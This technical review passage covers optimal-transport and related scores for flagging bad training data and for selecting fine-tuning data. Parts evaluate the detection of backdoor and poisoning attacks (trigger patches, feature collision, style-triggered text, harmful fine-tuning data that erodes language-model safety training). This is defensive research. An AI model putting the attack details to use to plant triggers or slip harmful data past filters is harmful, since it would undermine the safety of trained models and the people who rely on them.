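In the backdoor test, the transport score can flag a poisoned image without detecting the square. The embedding network still represents a frog relabelled "airplane" as a frog, so the image ranks high for the same reason as any other mislabelled image. One version of TracIn also did well in this test. After removing images, Just and colleagues retrained the model and tested the trigger on it. The attack weakened early with the transport score, but only after more than 13,000 removals with the other methods.

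Up to 8,000 of the first 10,000 images removed were good. Many of them may have been real airplanes. Relabelling raises the share of "airplane" images in the training set from 10% to 15%. The surplus has to move to other classes, which raises the potential of every image labelled "airplane". The cats in the earlier example got high scores for the same reason.

A larger trigger was easier to find. On a dataset of German traffic signs, Just and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into 1,764 of 35,888 images and changed their labels. The 5,000 images their method ranked worst included all 1,764, while the next best method needed about 11,000 to include them all.

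The feature-collision result is good only compared with other methods. The best competitor had to remove about 27,500 images to find as many of the 50 poisoned ones as the transport score did. Someone checking by hand with the transport score would still look at 275 images for each poisoned one. Removing images automatically did help, lowering the retrained model's confidence that the cat was a frog to below 40%.

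Just and colleagues may have measured accuracy after cleaning on the same images they used to compute the scores. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, so if they scored all 50,000 training images, their 10,000 validation images must have been the official test set. Reusing that set to measure test accuracy would affect the accuracy figures but not the detection rates.

### Fewer validation images

Halving the validation set to 5,000 images barely changed the detection of wrong labels, but with 2,000, 500 or 200 images the detection rate fell by more than half. That drop must apply only when few training examples are removed, because with 2,000 validation images the score still found 80% of the wrong labels after half the training set was removed. With 500 validation images, the score also detected wrong labels better than the other methods did with the same 500.

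The method uses the validation set both to train the embedding network and as the reference for the transport distance. A network trained on 10,000 validation images classified about 65% of the clean training images correctly, compared with about 25% for one trained on 500 images and 10% for guessing. If detection gets worse with a smaller validation set, the cause could therefore be a worse embedding, a worse reference set, or both.

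Mai and colleagues separated the effect of validation set size from that of the embedding by keeping a strong embedding network fixed. They used complementary labels, 25% of which were wrong. When they cut the validation set from 2,000 images to 200, the share of flagged CIFAR-10 images that really had wrong labels fell only from 95.5% to 91.5% for the old method with its class-wise cost. So most of the drop that Just and colleagues saw probably came from the embedding.

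### What the embedding network had already seen

According to Just and colleagues, their embedding network learned only from the validation set. Mai and colleagues, however, describe the CIFAR-10 network released with the method as trained on the clean labels of the training set. They found that it correctly classified 99.87% of the training images and 93.07% of the test images.

The two accounts must describe different networks, since one has 65% accuracy on the training images and the other has 99.87%. The 65% figure fits the method as Just and colleagues describe it, so their published results may well come from a network that had seen only validation images. But anyone who runs the released network on CIFAR-10 is using an embedding trained on the correct labels of the images being checked. It places a mislabelled picture of a cat among the cats because it learned from that picture's correct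 label.

The choice of embedding can make a large difference. The table shows results from Mai and colleagues, who scored the same CIFAR-10 images with three embeddings, again with 25% of the complementary labels wrong. The numbers are ranking probabilities, as in the test of the flip law, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the embedding network learned from | Old method | CAVA's label margin |
|---|---|---|
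| Clean labels of the whole training set | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Images and captions from elsewhere (CLIP) | 0.773 | 0.994 |
| The 2,000 validation images | 0.751 | 0.940 |

The old method looks almost perfect with the first network but is mediocre with the other two. The drop would probably be smaller for ordinary labels, because the label cost keeps 72% of its strength with ten classes and 25% wrong labels, compared with 17% for complementary labels.

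The network's architecture matters less. Just and colleagues detected wrong labels about equally well with VGG16, ResNet18 and PreActResNet18, three common image networks.

### Eleven methods on the same data

Jiang and colleagues compared eleven methods, including the transport score. Two of them, Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, had proposed some of the other methods, including the one that was best at finding wrong labels. The experiments used six tables of numbers, two text datasets and CIFAR-10. The team corrupted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the 1,000 examples in each training set, either by changing the label or by adding random noise to the features. They repeated each experiment 50 times.

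They used a clustering algorithm, rather than a chosen inspection budget, to divide the scores into two groups, and counted the worse group as flagged. They then calculated F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Random scores usually split the data in half, so when 20% of examples are bad, random scoring has a precision of 20%, a detection rate of 50%, and an F1 of about 0.29.

The transport score was no better than random at finding wrong labels. The best method was Data-OOB, which trains many models on random samples of the data and checks each example's label against the predictions of the models that did not train on it. On MiniBooNE, a table of physics measurements, Data-OOB reached an F1 of 0.65 when 20% of the labels were wrong, and nearest-neighbour Shapley values reached 0.53.

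On noisy features the transport score generally won by a wide margin, although its results varied a lot between datasets. Jiang and colleagues also tested how a model's accuracy changes as examples are removed or added in order of value. They rated each method against random scores:

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removing examples | Adding examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport score | no better | much better | better | better |
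| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |

No method was best at all four tasks. The Shapley values come closest to an all-round choice because they beat random scores on every task, but the transport score is better when broken sensors are the main concern.

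The result on wrong labels contradicts that of Just and colleagues, but several differences in setup could explain this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the ground cost, whose default settings respond mainly to noise in the features. The embedding is another likely reason. Just and colleagues embedded their data with a network trained to separate the ten classes, while the tables were not embedded. When two classes overlap in the raw numbers, the distance between the classes is small compared with the usual differences between rows, so a wrong label adds little to the cost. The cats among the dogs were hard to find for the same reason.

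The F1 score is also stricter than a detection curve, because a method can rank bad examples higher on average and still get a poor F1 if its scores have no gap where the clustering can split the examples.

### An MMD score with a classifier for the labels

The MMD score of Zhu and colleagues is an example's mean similarity to the validation examples minus its mean similarity to the other training examples. It performed best in their leave-one-out comparison.

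They add a second term to catch wrong labels. They train a classifier on the validation set and use it to predict the probability of each class for every training example. The second term is minus the straight-line distance between these probabilities and the label, written as 1 for the named class and 0 for the rest. If the classifier gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, the distance is 0.14 for the label "cat" and 1.27 for "dog".

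The final value is

0.97 × (similarity to validation data − similarity to training data) + 0.03 × label term,

and low values mark suspects. The small weight brings the two parts to a similar scale. Anyone implementing this should start from these signs and weights, because the paper's section on computation drops the minus sign of the label term, and its streaming algorithm also swaps the weights. Taken literally, both versions would raise the value of mislabelled examples.

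The label term measures how strongly a classifier disagrees with a label, which is unrelated to MMD as a distance between points. So when this method beats the transport score at finding wrong labels, the comparison is mostly between a classifier and transport, rather than between two distances.

### 10,000 noisy examples and 300 clean ones

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and STL-10) and two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AG News articles). They used 10,000 training examples for each dataset except STL-10, which is smaller and had 3,700. They corrupted 20% of the training examples and used 300 clean validation examples. To make features noisy, they added white noise to images and replaced random words in texts.

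Their method ranked first in six of the eight combinations of dataset and corruption and second in the other two. The transport score was competitive on noisy features but not on wrong labels, consistent with Jiang and colleagues' findings. On AG News with replaced words, every method except theirs was close to random, including the transport score.

Other experiments used malicious examples. On CIFAR-10, with 3% of the images poisoned, the transport score did poorly on BadNets, a backdoor attack that uses a small trigger patch. On feature collision attacks, it did slightly better than the MMD-based method at the start of the ranking. On AG News, with 10% poisoned, it was about as good as the MMD-based method at finding harmful fine-tuning data but much worse at finding texts whose trigger was a writing style.

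In a further test, they removed the lowest-valued examples from data with 20% wrong labels. On STL-10, the transport score did not improve the trained model's accuracy, while their own method, Data-OOB and nearest-neighbour Shapley values all improved it by a similar amount. On IMDB, nearly every method could remove 30% of the data without loss, so that test is weak evidence of which one is best.

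The most striking difference was in how many validation examples the methods needed. On IMDB, Zhu and colleagues counted how many of the 20% lowest-valued examples were corrupted. The transport score needed 9,000 validation reviews to reach 77%, while their method needed 30. They describe the corruption as noisy features in the text but as label noise in the figure's caption. If it was label noise, the classifier could account for much of the gap.

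For noisy features, part of the explanation is that every validation example must receive its full share of the mass. With 30 validation reviews, each must receive the mass of 333 training examples, even an odd one that few of them resemble. MMD only averages similarities, so an odd review shifts each average by at most a thirtieth.

Small differences in class proportions also affect the two scores differently. In the earlier example, with 51% cats in the training set and 50% in the validation set, the gap between a cat's potential and a dog's was 1 with exact transport and 0.61 with ε = 0.1. If the MMD kernel gives two animals of the same kind a similarity of 1 and a cat and a dog a similarity of 0, a cat's value is 0.50 − 0.51 = −0.01 and a dog's is 0.50 − 0.49 = +0.01, so the gap is only 0.02.

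However, the test conditions also favour MMD. Zhu and colleagues corrupted at least 3% of the examples in every test, and the MMD score gets weaker when bad examples are rare. Let η be the share of bad examples in the training set, and suppose the good ones come from the same source as the validation set. The training average is then (1 − η) times the average over good examples plus η times the average over bad ones, so for a large sample

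score = η × (mean similarity to good examples − mean similarity to bad examples).

Suppose two examples of the same kind have an average similarity of 0.5, and a good and a bad example have an average similarity of 0.1. If a fraction η of the training examples are bad, good examples score +0.4η and bad ones −0.4η. These scores are ±0.08 when 20% of the examples are bad, but only ±0.0004 when 0.1% are, as in the feature-collision test of Just and colleagues. If similarities vary by about 0.1 from one validation example to the next, an average over 300 of them has an error of about 0.006, roughly 15 times the size of the smaller scores. By contrast, the optimal transport potential of an example far from all validation data stays high however rare such examples are.

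The competing methods also ran with OpenDataVal's default settings, and Data-OOB trained 100 models instead of the usual 1,000. Tuning the ground cost or ε for each dataset might improve optimal transport's results. By contrast, Just and colleagues gave every method 10,000 validation images, far more than many projects have, and did not compare against MMD. The evidence favours the MMD-based method when clean examples are few and errors are common, but none of these studies compared the two methods with many clean examples and very rare outliers.

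### Detection without the transport step

Mai and colleagues asked whether solving the transport problem helps at all. Their label margin uses the potential f(k) that an image would have if its label were k:

f(k) = −ε log Σ_j b_j exp((g_j − d_j − [1 if validation image j is not in class k]) / ε),

where d_j is the feature cost from the image to validation image j, and b_j is that image's mass. The transport problem enters only through the validation potentials g_j. Setting them all to zero removes it.

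This leaves a classifier in which each validation image adds exp(−d_j/ε) to the score of its own class, so close images count most. Mai and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and scale the costs so that the median is 1. An image that is 0.05 further away than another then has less than 1% of the other's weight, so the classifier is close to a nearest-neighbour rule.

The experiments compared the two versions on five datasets, using CLIP embeddings. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and CLMIN-10 consists of ImageNet pictures. The datasets in the first two columns contain artificial mistakes, and those in the last three contain mistakes made by human annotators.

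| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CLCIFAR-10 | CLCIFAR-20 | CLMIN-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With transport | 0.994 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| Potentials set to zero | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.965 |

The scores for finding corrupted examples with and without transport differed by less than 0.006 everywhere. With an embedding network trained only on the validation images, the version without transport scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20. It also scored higher with CLIP embeddings and only 50 validation images from CIFAR-10, 0.981 against 0.978. Training on the cleaned data gave similar results, except that on CLCIFAR-20 the version with transport was three points more accurate when the flagged images were reused.

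The formula shows why the potentials matter so little. Suppose an image is 0.2 from the nearest cats and 1.0 from the nearest dogs. The cats outweigh the dogs in the vote unless the dogs' potential g exceeds the cats' by about 0.8. When both datasets have the same class proportions, nothing makes the potentials differ by that much.

When the proportions differ, the prices move in the wrong direction. Suppose, ignoring the label charge, that half of the training images are cats but only a tenth of the validation images are. Most training cats then have to go to validation dogs. By complementary slackness, the dog price must exceed the cat price by exactly 0.8, so that both routes are equally good. An ordinary cat then matches dogs as well as it matches cats, and any small variation can change the vote. When Mai and colleagues cut five of the ten validation classes to a fifth of their size,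 detection fell to 0.920 with transport but stayed at 0.985 without it. Thinning five training classes instead gave 0.983 with transport and 0.994 without.

Mai and colleagues conclude that a classifier fitted on the validation set detects these mistakes as well as their method does. They are unlikely to have reached this conclusion through wishful thinking, because it counts against the transport step in their method.

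Their experiments cover only complementary labels on images, but the vote works the same way for ordinary labels, where a label is suspect if it differs from the winning class. For random label errors, a calculation from the numbers of Just and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Suppose their network, which is 65% accurate, flags every image whose label differs from its prediction. It then flags 35% of the 37,500 correctly labelled images, or about 13,100. It misses a wrong label only if its own mistake matches that label, and the chance of this is 35%/9, or about 4%. So it flags about 12,000 of the 12,500 wrong labels.

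The roughly 25,000 flagged images include 96% of the wrong labels. The best competing method in that test found about 80% when it flagged the same number of images. Just and colleagues also report that the transport score was clearly better at finding bad data than the same kind of network trained directly on the validation set. They do not explain how they turned the network's output into a ranking, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison was fair.

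Comparing labels with a classifier's predictions may miss noisy features, because a noisy picture of a frog still has the right label and the classifier may agree with it. The margin doesn't help either, because it cancels the part of the potential that measures how unusual the picture is. For this task, the simplest alternative to transport is the distance to the nearest validation examples, which the potential reduces to when ε is small and the dual variables of the validation examples are zero. Just and colleagues did not compare their method with this one, so it is unclear how much of their good results on noisy images came from transport and how much from the embedding.

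## Scoring large training sets in batches

The cost table is the main obstacle to scoring very large training sets. Kessler and colleagues calculate that a table with 100,000 examples on each side takes at least 74 GB of memory, and one with a million on each side takes at least 7,450 GB. These figures assume eight bytes per number, so four-byte numbers would halve them.

Validation sets are usually much smaller than training sets, which reduces the memory needed for the table of pairwise distances. For a million training images, the table takes 40 GB with 10,000 validation images and 8 GB with 2,000, at four bytes per number. Doubling the training set doubles the memory if the validation set stays the same size, but quadruples it if the validation set doubles too.

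### Storing only the validation potentials

A program can also recompute the costs in every iteration instead of storing the table. If it handles 10,000 training images at a time, each chunk of costs takes only 0.4 GB with 10,000 validation images, and the answer doesn't change.

The training potentials don't need to stay in memory either, since the Sinkhorn update gives each f_i from the validation potentials g. Substituting that update into the regularised dual leaves a problem in g alone:

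maximise (average over i of f_i(g)) + (average of g), where f_i(g) is the value that the update gives.

The slope with respect to g_j is b_j minus the mass that validation example j currently receives. That mass is an average over the training examples, so a random sample gives an estimate of the slope, and g can improve step by step without a full pass through the data. *Fast and Large-Scale Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) applies the same reduction to unbalanced transport, solving for one side's potentials and computing the other's from a formula.

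Scoring in batches works well only if validation potentials fitted on some training examples can also score the others accurately. Mai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the old class-wise cost, where 25% of the complementary labels were mistaken. They scored each half of the training images with potentials fitted on the other half. The probability of ranking a mistaken label below a correct one was 0.962, compared with 0.971 when they fitted and scored all the images together.

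### Transport between batches

Kessler and colleagues' method, SAVA, splits both datasets, so it can also handle a large validation set. With 50,000 training and 10,000 validation images, it works as follows:

1. Divide both sets at random into batches of 1,024 images, which gives 49 training batches and 10 validation batches.
2. Solve a regularised transport problem for each of the 490 pairs of batches. Keep the distance, and turn the training potentials into transport scores within the batch.
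3. Put the 490 distances in a 49 × 10 table and use it as the ground cost of another transport problem, in which each training batch has a mass of 1/49 and each validation batch a mass of 1/10. The solution is a batch plan, with entries Q_ij.
4. Give each image in training batch i the score Σ_j Q_ij × (its score against validation batch j).

Each row of Q sums to 1/49, so the final score is a weighted mean of the image's ten scores, divided by 49. The division doesn't affect the ranking. *On Transportation of Mini-batches* (2021) had already used a plan between batches in this way, instead of a plain average over pairs.

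The distance that comes out of step 3 is generally too high. Suppose the training and validation sets both consist of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the exact distance is zero, but the batches differ:

| | Validation batch {0, 2} | Validation batch {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Training batch {0, 1} | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Training batch {2, 3} | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The best batch plan uses the two closest pairs of batches, for a distance of 0.5. The plain average over all four pairs is 1. Neither is zero, because a distance of zero would require matching the training point at 1 to the validation point at 1, which is in the other batch.

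With exact transport and equal batches, the batched distance is never lower than the exact distance between the full datasets. Combining the plan between batches with the plans inside each pair of batches gives a valid plan for the full datasets, and the exact distance is the lowest cost of any valid plan. The argument doesn't quite hold when batches are unequal. If 50,000 images are split into batches of 1,024, the last batch has only 848, and because it has the same total mass as the others, each of its images counts for 21% more.

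### Batch size and class distances

The two distances agree when one batch holds the whole of each dataset or when every batch holds a single example. In both cases SAVA needs the full cost table, either within a pair of batches or between the batches. For two sets of a million examples, batches of 1,000 are the best compromise for memory, because both tables then have a million entries, or 4 MB each. SAVA doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the pairs together still contain every original cost.

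Kessler and colleagues tried batches of 128 to 4,096 images on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels. Detection of the wrong labels improved with batch size and levelled off at about 1,024 images. Batches of 4,096 took less time because there were fewer pairs to solve.

The class-wise cost adds computation because each pair of batches needs its own table of distances between classes. For CIFAR-10, that means 100 small transport problems per pair, or 49,000 in all. In SAVA, Kessler and colleagues compute the class distances only for the first pair and reuse them for the rest. This barely changed detection and cut the running time to about that of LAVA, the original method of Just and colleagues. But on 10,000 training and 10,000 validation images, Mai and colleagues measured 45 seconds for LAVA and 300 for SAVA, so the relative speed seems to depend heavily on the settings.

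The saved table comes from about 100 images per class on each side, which appears to be enough for ten classes. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 1,024 would have about one image per class, so the distance between two classes would be based on about one image from each.

### Scores from different batches

SAVA centres its scores within each batch, so the scores in every training batch add up to zero, whether the batch is clean or mostly bad. Suppose batch A has 1,000 good photographs and batch B has 100 good ones and 900 blurred ones. A good photograph has a potential of 0 and a blurred one has a potential of 3. The mean potential in B is 2.7, and the scores (before the division that affects all of them equally) are:

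| | Good, batch A | Good, batch B | Blurred, batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred within the batch | 0 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| With the batch potential added | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The centred scores barely separate the blurred photographs from the good ones in A. If all of B were blurred, every photograph in both batches would score zero.

The second row of the table shows the repair. When mass moves onto an example in batch i, it changes the proportions inside the batch and also the total mass of the batch. By the chain rule, the gradient of the two-level distance is therefore

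F_i + K × Σ_j Q_ij × (score against validation batch j),

apart from a factor of almost 1 in the scores, where K is the number of training batches and F_i is the potential of batch i in the batch-level problem. Kessler and colleagues do calculate F_i, as the value of a whole batch, but leave it out of their formula for single examples. With one example per batch, F_i would be the entire score, and the centred part would contain no information at all.

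Random batches mostly avoid this problem. If 30% of a large dataset is bad, the share in a random batch of 1,024 typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points, so the batch means differ by only about 1.4% of the gap between good and bad potentials. Data sorted by website or seller need to be shuffled first. Random batches also vary in their mix of classes, and a class that is slightly too common in one batch gets higher scores there, as the surplus cats did in earlier examples. Kessler and colleagues compared random batches with batches containing equal numbers from each class, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with noisy features, and found little difference.

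The same difficulty comes up when people solve a separate problem for each class. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, do this to stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. They forbid transport between classes and weight each training example in proportion to exp(−f_i/τ), where f_i is the example's potential. A constant shared by all the potentials cancels out of these weights. But when each class has its own arbitrary constant, a higher constant lowers the weight of every example in that class relative to other classes, so the potentials need a common scale before they are pooled.

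### Corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a million clothing photographs

Kessler and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 in the same four ways as Just and colleagues, with wrong labels or noisy features in 30% of the images and a backdoor or feature collision in 10%. They report the detection rate when 25% of the images are inspected. When 30% are corrupted, the rate can't exceed 83%, because there are more corrupted images than inspected ones.

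On a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, LAVA did well on small samples but ran out of memory when scoring all 50,000 images. With noisy features, some runs failed above 10,000 images. SAVA ran at every size and kept its detection rate on all four corruptions. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values and Data-OOB also scaled to the full set. SAVA found more bad images than either method on noisy features and feature collision, but was no better on wrong labels.

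Batch-wise LAVA, a simpler baseline, solves the same pairs but averages the scores over the validation batches instead of using the batch plan. At the standard batch size, its detection rates were similar to SAVA's on all the corruptions. But in a test with 5,000 training and 2,000 validation images, its detection rate dropped sharply for both small and large batches, while SAVA's did not.

Kessler and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights in the batch plan. This is plausible for small batches, because some of the validation batches represent the clean data poorly. But the weights can't fully explain the difference for large batches. When a batch can hold all 2,000 validation images, there is only one validation batch to weight, so the two methods as described give the same ranking within each training batch.

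The larger test used Clothing1M, which has over a million web photographs in 14 classes, with unreliable labels and a curated validation set. Training a ResNet18 classifier on all the noisy photographs gave 67.6% accuracy, and removing photographs at random made no difference. Removing those that SAVA ranked worst raised accuracy to at most 70.0%. Batch-wise LAVA and EL2N, which scores examples by the errors of several partly trained networks, also raised accuracy, but by less than SAVA.

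The gain of 2.4 points is much larger than the variation between runs (0.2), but it required clean data beyond the validation set, because the embedding network was trained on a separate set of 47,570 photographs with clean labels. That network is also a classifier, and Kessler and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of removing the photographs whose labels differ from its predictions. Mai and colleagues later found that the transport step added almost nothing to a classifier's vote on complementary labels, which makes that comparison more important.

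### Splitting only the training set

A small validation set doesn't need to be split. Mai and colleagues divide the training set at random into equal tasks, five by default, and compare each task with the whole validation set. Every training example is then scored against all the clean data, so no batch plan is necessary. They also select examples within each task, removing either a fixed share or every example with a label margin of zero or less, so they never compare scores from different tasks. Removing a fixed share assumes that all tasks have about the same proportion of bad examples, which is a safe assumption for large random tasks.

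One test used a million images, made by enlarging CIFAR-10 with altered copies of its images and giving 25% of them mistaken complementary labels. With five tasks of 200,000 images and 2,000 validation images, CAVA scored the whole set in about 4 minutes. The old class-wise method, split into the same tasks, took about 2.5 hours, mainly because, unlike CAVA, it must solve transport problems between classes.

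| Data used for training | Accuracy after 20 epochs | Accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.1% | not run |
| Old method, worst 35% of each task removed | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| CAVA, worst 25% of each task removed | 86.0% | 90.5% |

These are the best results for each method. The share of data CAVA removed equals the true share of mistakes, which a user wouldn't normally know, and removing only 15% gave 25.0% after 20 epochs (passes through the data). The embedding network had also learned from correct labels. The run is good evidence about speed, but altered copies of 50,000 pictures are far less varied than a million pictures from the web.

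Mai and colleagues also measured peak graphics memory, with 10,000 validation images:

| Training images | LAVA | SAVA | CAVA, scoring step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.65 GB | 3.00 GB | 0.35 GB |
| 20,000 | 43.00 GB | 3.00 GB | 0.65 GB |
| 50,000 | out of memory | 3.00 GB | 1.55 GB |
| 1,000,000 | out of memory | not measured | 1.86 GB |

The comparison is biased toward CAVA because CAVA's figures leave out the embedding step. The cost table for 10,000 by 10,000 images takes only 0.4 GB, about 2% of the memory LAVA used, so most of that memory went to other parts of the program. An implementation that used less memory could probably score much larger datasets without batches.

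### Data that arrive over time

Zhu and colleagues consider training sets that keep growing. Their MMD score uses each example's average similarity to the rest of the training set. When m new examples arrive, the program computes only their similarities to the N existing examples and adjusts the averages. In their test, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images arrived in 100 batches, and updating the MMD scores was 50 times faster overall than rerunning LAVA after each batch.

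Most of that factor comes from the repetition. If a method's running time is proportional to the number of training examples, rerunning it 100 times on an evenly growing set takes about 50 times as long as running it once on the full set. In a single run on a fixed dataset, Zhu and colleagues found the two methods similarly fast. A transport method could also avoid most of the reruns by scoring new examples with the existing validation potentials and solving again only occasionally, but they didn't test this.

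For very large training sets, computing the MMD score from scratch takes more computation than computing the optimal transport score. MMD compares every pair of training examples, and a million examples have about 500 billion pairs. A Sinkhorn iteration against 2,000 validation examples processes 2 billion pairs, so it takes about 250 iterations to match the computation for MMD.

### Sliced and tree-based distances

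Other fast methods avoid the cost table. Sliced transport projects the data onto many random lines and averages the distances between the projections. Tree-based transport arranges the points on a tree, multiplies the length of each branch by the surplus or shortage of mass beyond it, and adds up the results. Kessler and colleagues say these methods may not suit data valuation, because the line or tree speeds up computing the distance, while scoring needs the gradient.

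Both distances have gradients with respect to mass, but they are gradients of a different distance from the original one. Suppose the validation points are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and a stray training example lies at the centre, √2 from every corner. When the points are projected onto a diagonal, two of the corners land exactly on the stray example, so its distance to the nearest validation point is 0. On a horizontal line, that distance is 1. The sliced score averages over such projections, each with its own transport plan, and none of these plans has to match the one in the original space.

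On a tree, an example's potential is the sum of the branch lengths between it and the root, each counted as positive if the training set has more mass beyond that branch than the validation set and negative if it has less. Examples at the same leaf get identical scores even if their embeddings differ, and a nearly balanced branch can switch sign when a single example moves. The class-wise cost is also an obstacle because the lines or the tree would have to represent distances between labels as well as between embeddings.

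## Choosing fine-tuning data for language models, and other uses

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, for example to make a general language model better at legal questions. Developers often have only a few dozen to a few thousand examples of the task, plus a pool of thousands or millions of other texts, most of them irrelevant. They can run the transport calculation with the task examples in place of the clean validation set, then add the texts with the lowest transport scores to the fine-tuning data instead of deleting those with the highest. A high score does not suggest an error here, because even an error-free recipe is far from every legal question.

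Fine-tuning data for language models usually has no class labels, so the class-wise cost can't be computed. Some methods instead compare embeddings of whole texts. Others represent each example by the gradient of a model's loss on it. The gradient depends on the answer as well as the question, so correct and wrong answers to the same question have different representations.

### Moving the pretraining data towards a task

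Kang, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Get more for less*, argue that a model fine-tuned briefly on a few texts still mostly reflects its pretraining data. They therefore treat it as a model trained on a mixture, in which the selected texts have a small share λ and the pretraining data have the rest. They select texts that bring this mixture close to the task, rather than the texts that most resemble the task themselves.

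In their example, 99% of the pretraining data is about cats and 1% is about dogs, while the task is half cats and half dogs. Suppose λ = 0.1. Selecting equal numbers of cat and dog texts raises the share of dogs in the mixture from 1% to 5.9%. Selecting the same number of texts, all about dogs, raises it to 10.9%, about twice the gain.

When λ is small, the change in the transport distance depends only on the mean potential of the selected texts, so the best choice is the texts with the lowest transport scores. The distance should be measured from the pretraining data, but developers often keep that secret, so Kang and colleagues use the pool itself instead. They then solve one transport problem to score the whole pool, and can process millions of texts in less than an hour on one GPU.

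They first tried to make GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, less toxic. The pool was web text like GPT-2's training data, and the reference set was 2,500 texts that an automatic detector had rated as clean. They fine-tuned the model on 20,000 selected texts, then generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 toxic prompts. The table shows how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, and the model's average accuracy on eight unrelated tasks.

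| How the texts were selected | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67% | 42.2% |
| At random | 58% | 42.9% |
| By word statistics (DSIR) | 63% | 42.1% |
| Lowest toxicity ratings | 44% | 41.3% |
| Transport, towards clean texts | 28% | 40.8% |
| Transport, away from toxic texts | 39% | 42.6% |

Selecting texts by optimal transport worked better than selecting those with the lowest toxicity ratings. This fits the argument about mixtures, since many of the lowest-rated texts may be ordinary prose that the model already predicts well.

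The other gains were smaller. Kang and colleagues gave BERT, an older model, extra training on 50,000 selected texts, then trained it on up to 5,000 labelled examples for each of eight language tasks. The average score rose from 75.3 to 78.4, but it reached 78.3 and 78.2 with two other selection methods, so nearly all of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the choice of method.

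Choosing the texts that reduce the distance fastest is also not always the best way to prepare a model for a task. Suppose a pool of a million texts is 98% about cats, 1% about dogs and 1% about birds, and the task is 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% birds. In the embedding, dogs are 1 away from cats, and birds are 2 away from both. The surplus cat mass has to move to dogs and birds, so the potential is 1 lower for a dog text than for a cat text, and 2 lower for a bird text. The 10,000 texts with the lowest scores are all about birds, although the shortage of dog texts is larger.

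### Nearest neighbours among gradients

*TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2024) minimises the distance between the selected examples and the task, ignoring the pretraining data. It represents each example by its loss gradient, summed over several saved versions of the model. These gradients vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, and those directions would dominate a straight-line distance. *TAROT* therefore whitens the gradients, transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, and then scales each gradient to length one.

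In a test on forecasting the movement of cars, whitening made the distances much better at predicting how a model's outputs change when its training set changes. The correlation was 0.098 with whitening and 0.017 without it, though even 0.098 is weak.

Finding the subset with the smallest distance would require checking far too many subsets. Feng and colleagues instead select the pool example nearest to each task example, then the second nearest, and so on until the budget runs out. This selection resembles the weighting that minimises the distance when the weights can be chosen freely. The potentials are used only to choose which examples to take in the last round, when there is no room for all of them, and to set how often each selected example is repeated during training.

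In a second version, Feng and colleagues use the whole-set distance to decide how many examples to select. They split the task examples into ten parts, select neighbours of one part, and measure the distance from the selected examples to the other nine parts. They stop selecting when that distance starts to rise, then repeat this for each part and combine the selections.

Both versions were tested on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with a pool of public instruction datasets. The target tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. LESS, an earlier method, favors examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the task examples.

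| Training data | Llama, MMLU | Llama, BBH | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 63.8 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| Random 5% | 64.7 | 60.8 | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| LESS, 5% | 65.7 | 62.6 | 74.3 | 66.3 |
| TAROT, 5% | 66.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| TAROT, size set by the distance | 65.7 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 68.9 |

The runs in the last row used only 0.09% to 0.21% of the pool, with repeats. On BBH, Qwen improved almost as much (to 68.7) when Llama's gradients chose the data, so the selection was not specific to one model. Qwen's MMLU results hardly changed.

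Nearest-neighbour selection follows the task examples closely, including any unusual ones. Feng and colleagues warn that it may overfit when the target set is small or very specialised.

### A safe reference set and a harmful one

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, so that it starts to answer harmful requests, even if only a few of the examples are harmful. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a way to reduce this with two reference sets. The safe set has 50 checked examples from the user's own task, and the harmful set has 5,000 examples from a public collection. The method looks for weights w on the fine-tuning examples that minimise

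½ × OT(w, safe set) − ½ × OT(w, harmful set).

The ground cost between two examples is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, which come from the last layer of the safety-trained model at the end of each example. The method scores examples by their weights rather than by the potentials. It minimises the transport cost of the regularised plans, excluding the regularisation penalty, so it needs automatic differentiation to update the weights. It then keeps the 80% of examples with the largest weights for fine-tuning.

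In the tests, 10% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Another language model judged the answers to 1,000 harmful requests and rated how helpful the fine-tuned model was on its task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SlimOrca, a set of general instructions:

| Data selection | Harmful answers | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 3.76 |
| Random 80% | 36.0% | 3.75 |
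| Word statistics (DSIR) | 23.5% | 3.81 |
| Towards the safe set only | 22.4% | 3.78 |
| Away from the harmful set only | 44.1% | 3.78 |
| Both | 19.7% | 3.90 |
| Both, with a general safe set | 54.3% | 3.82 |

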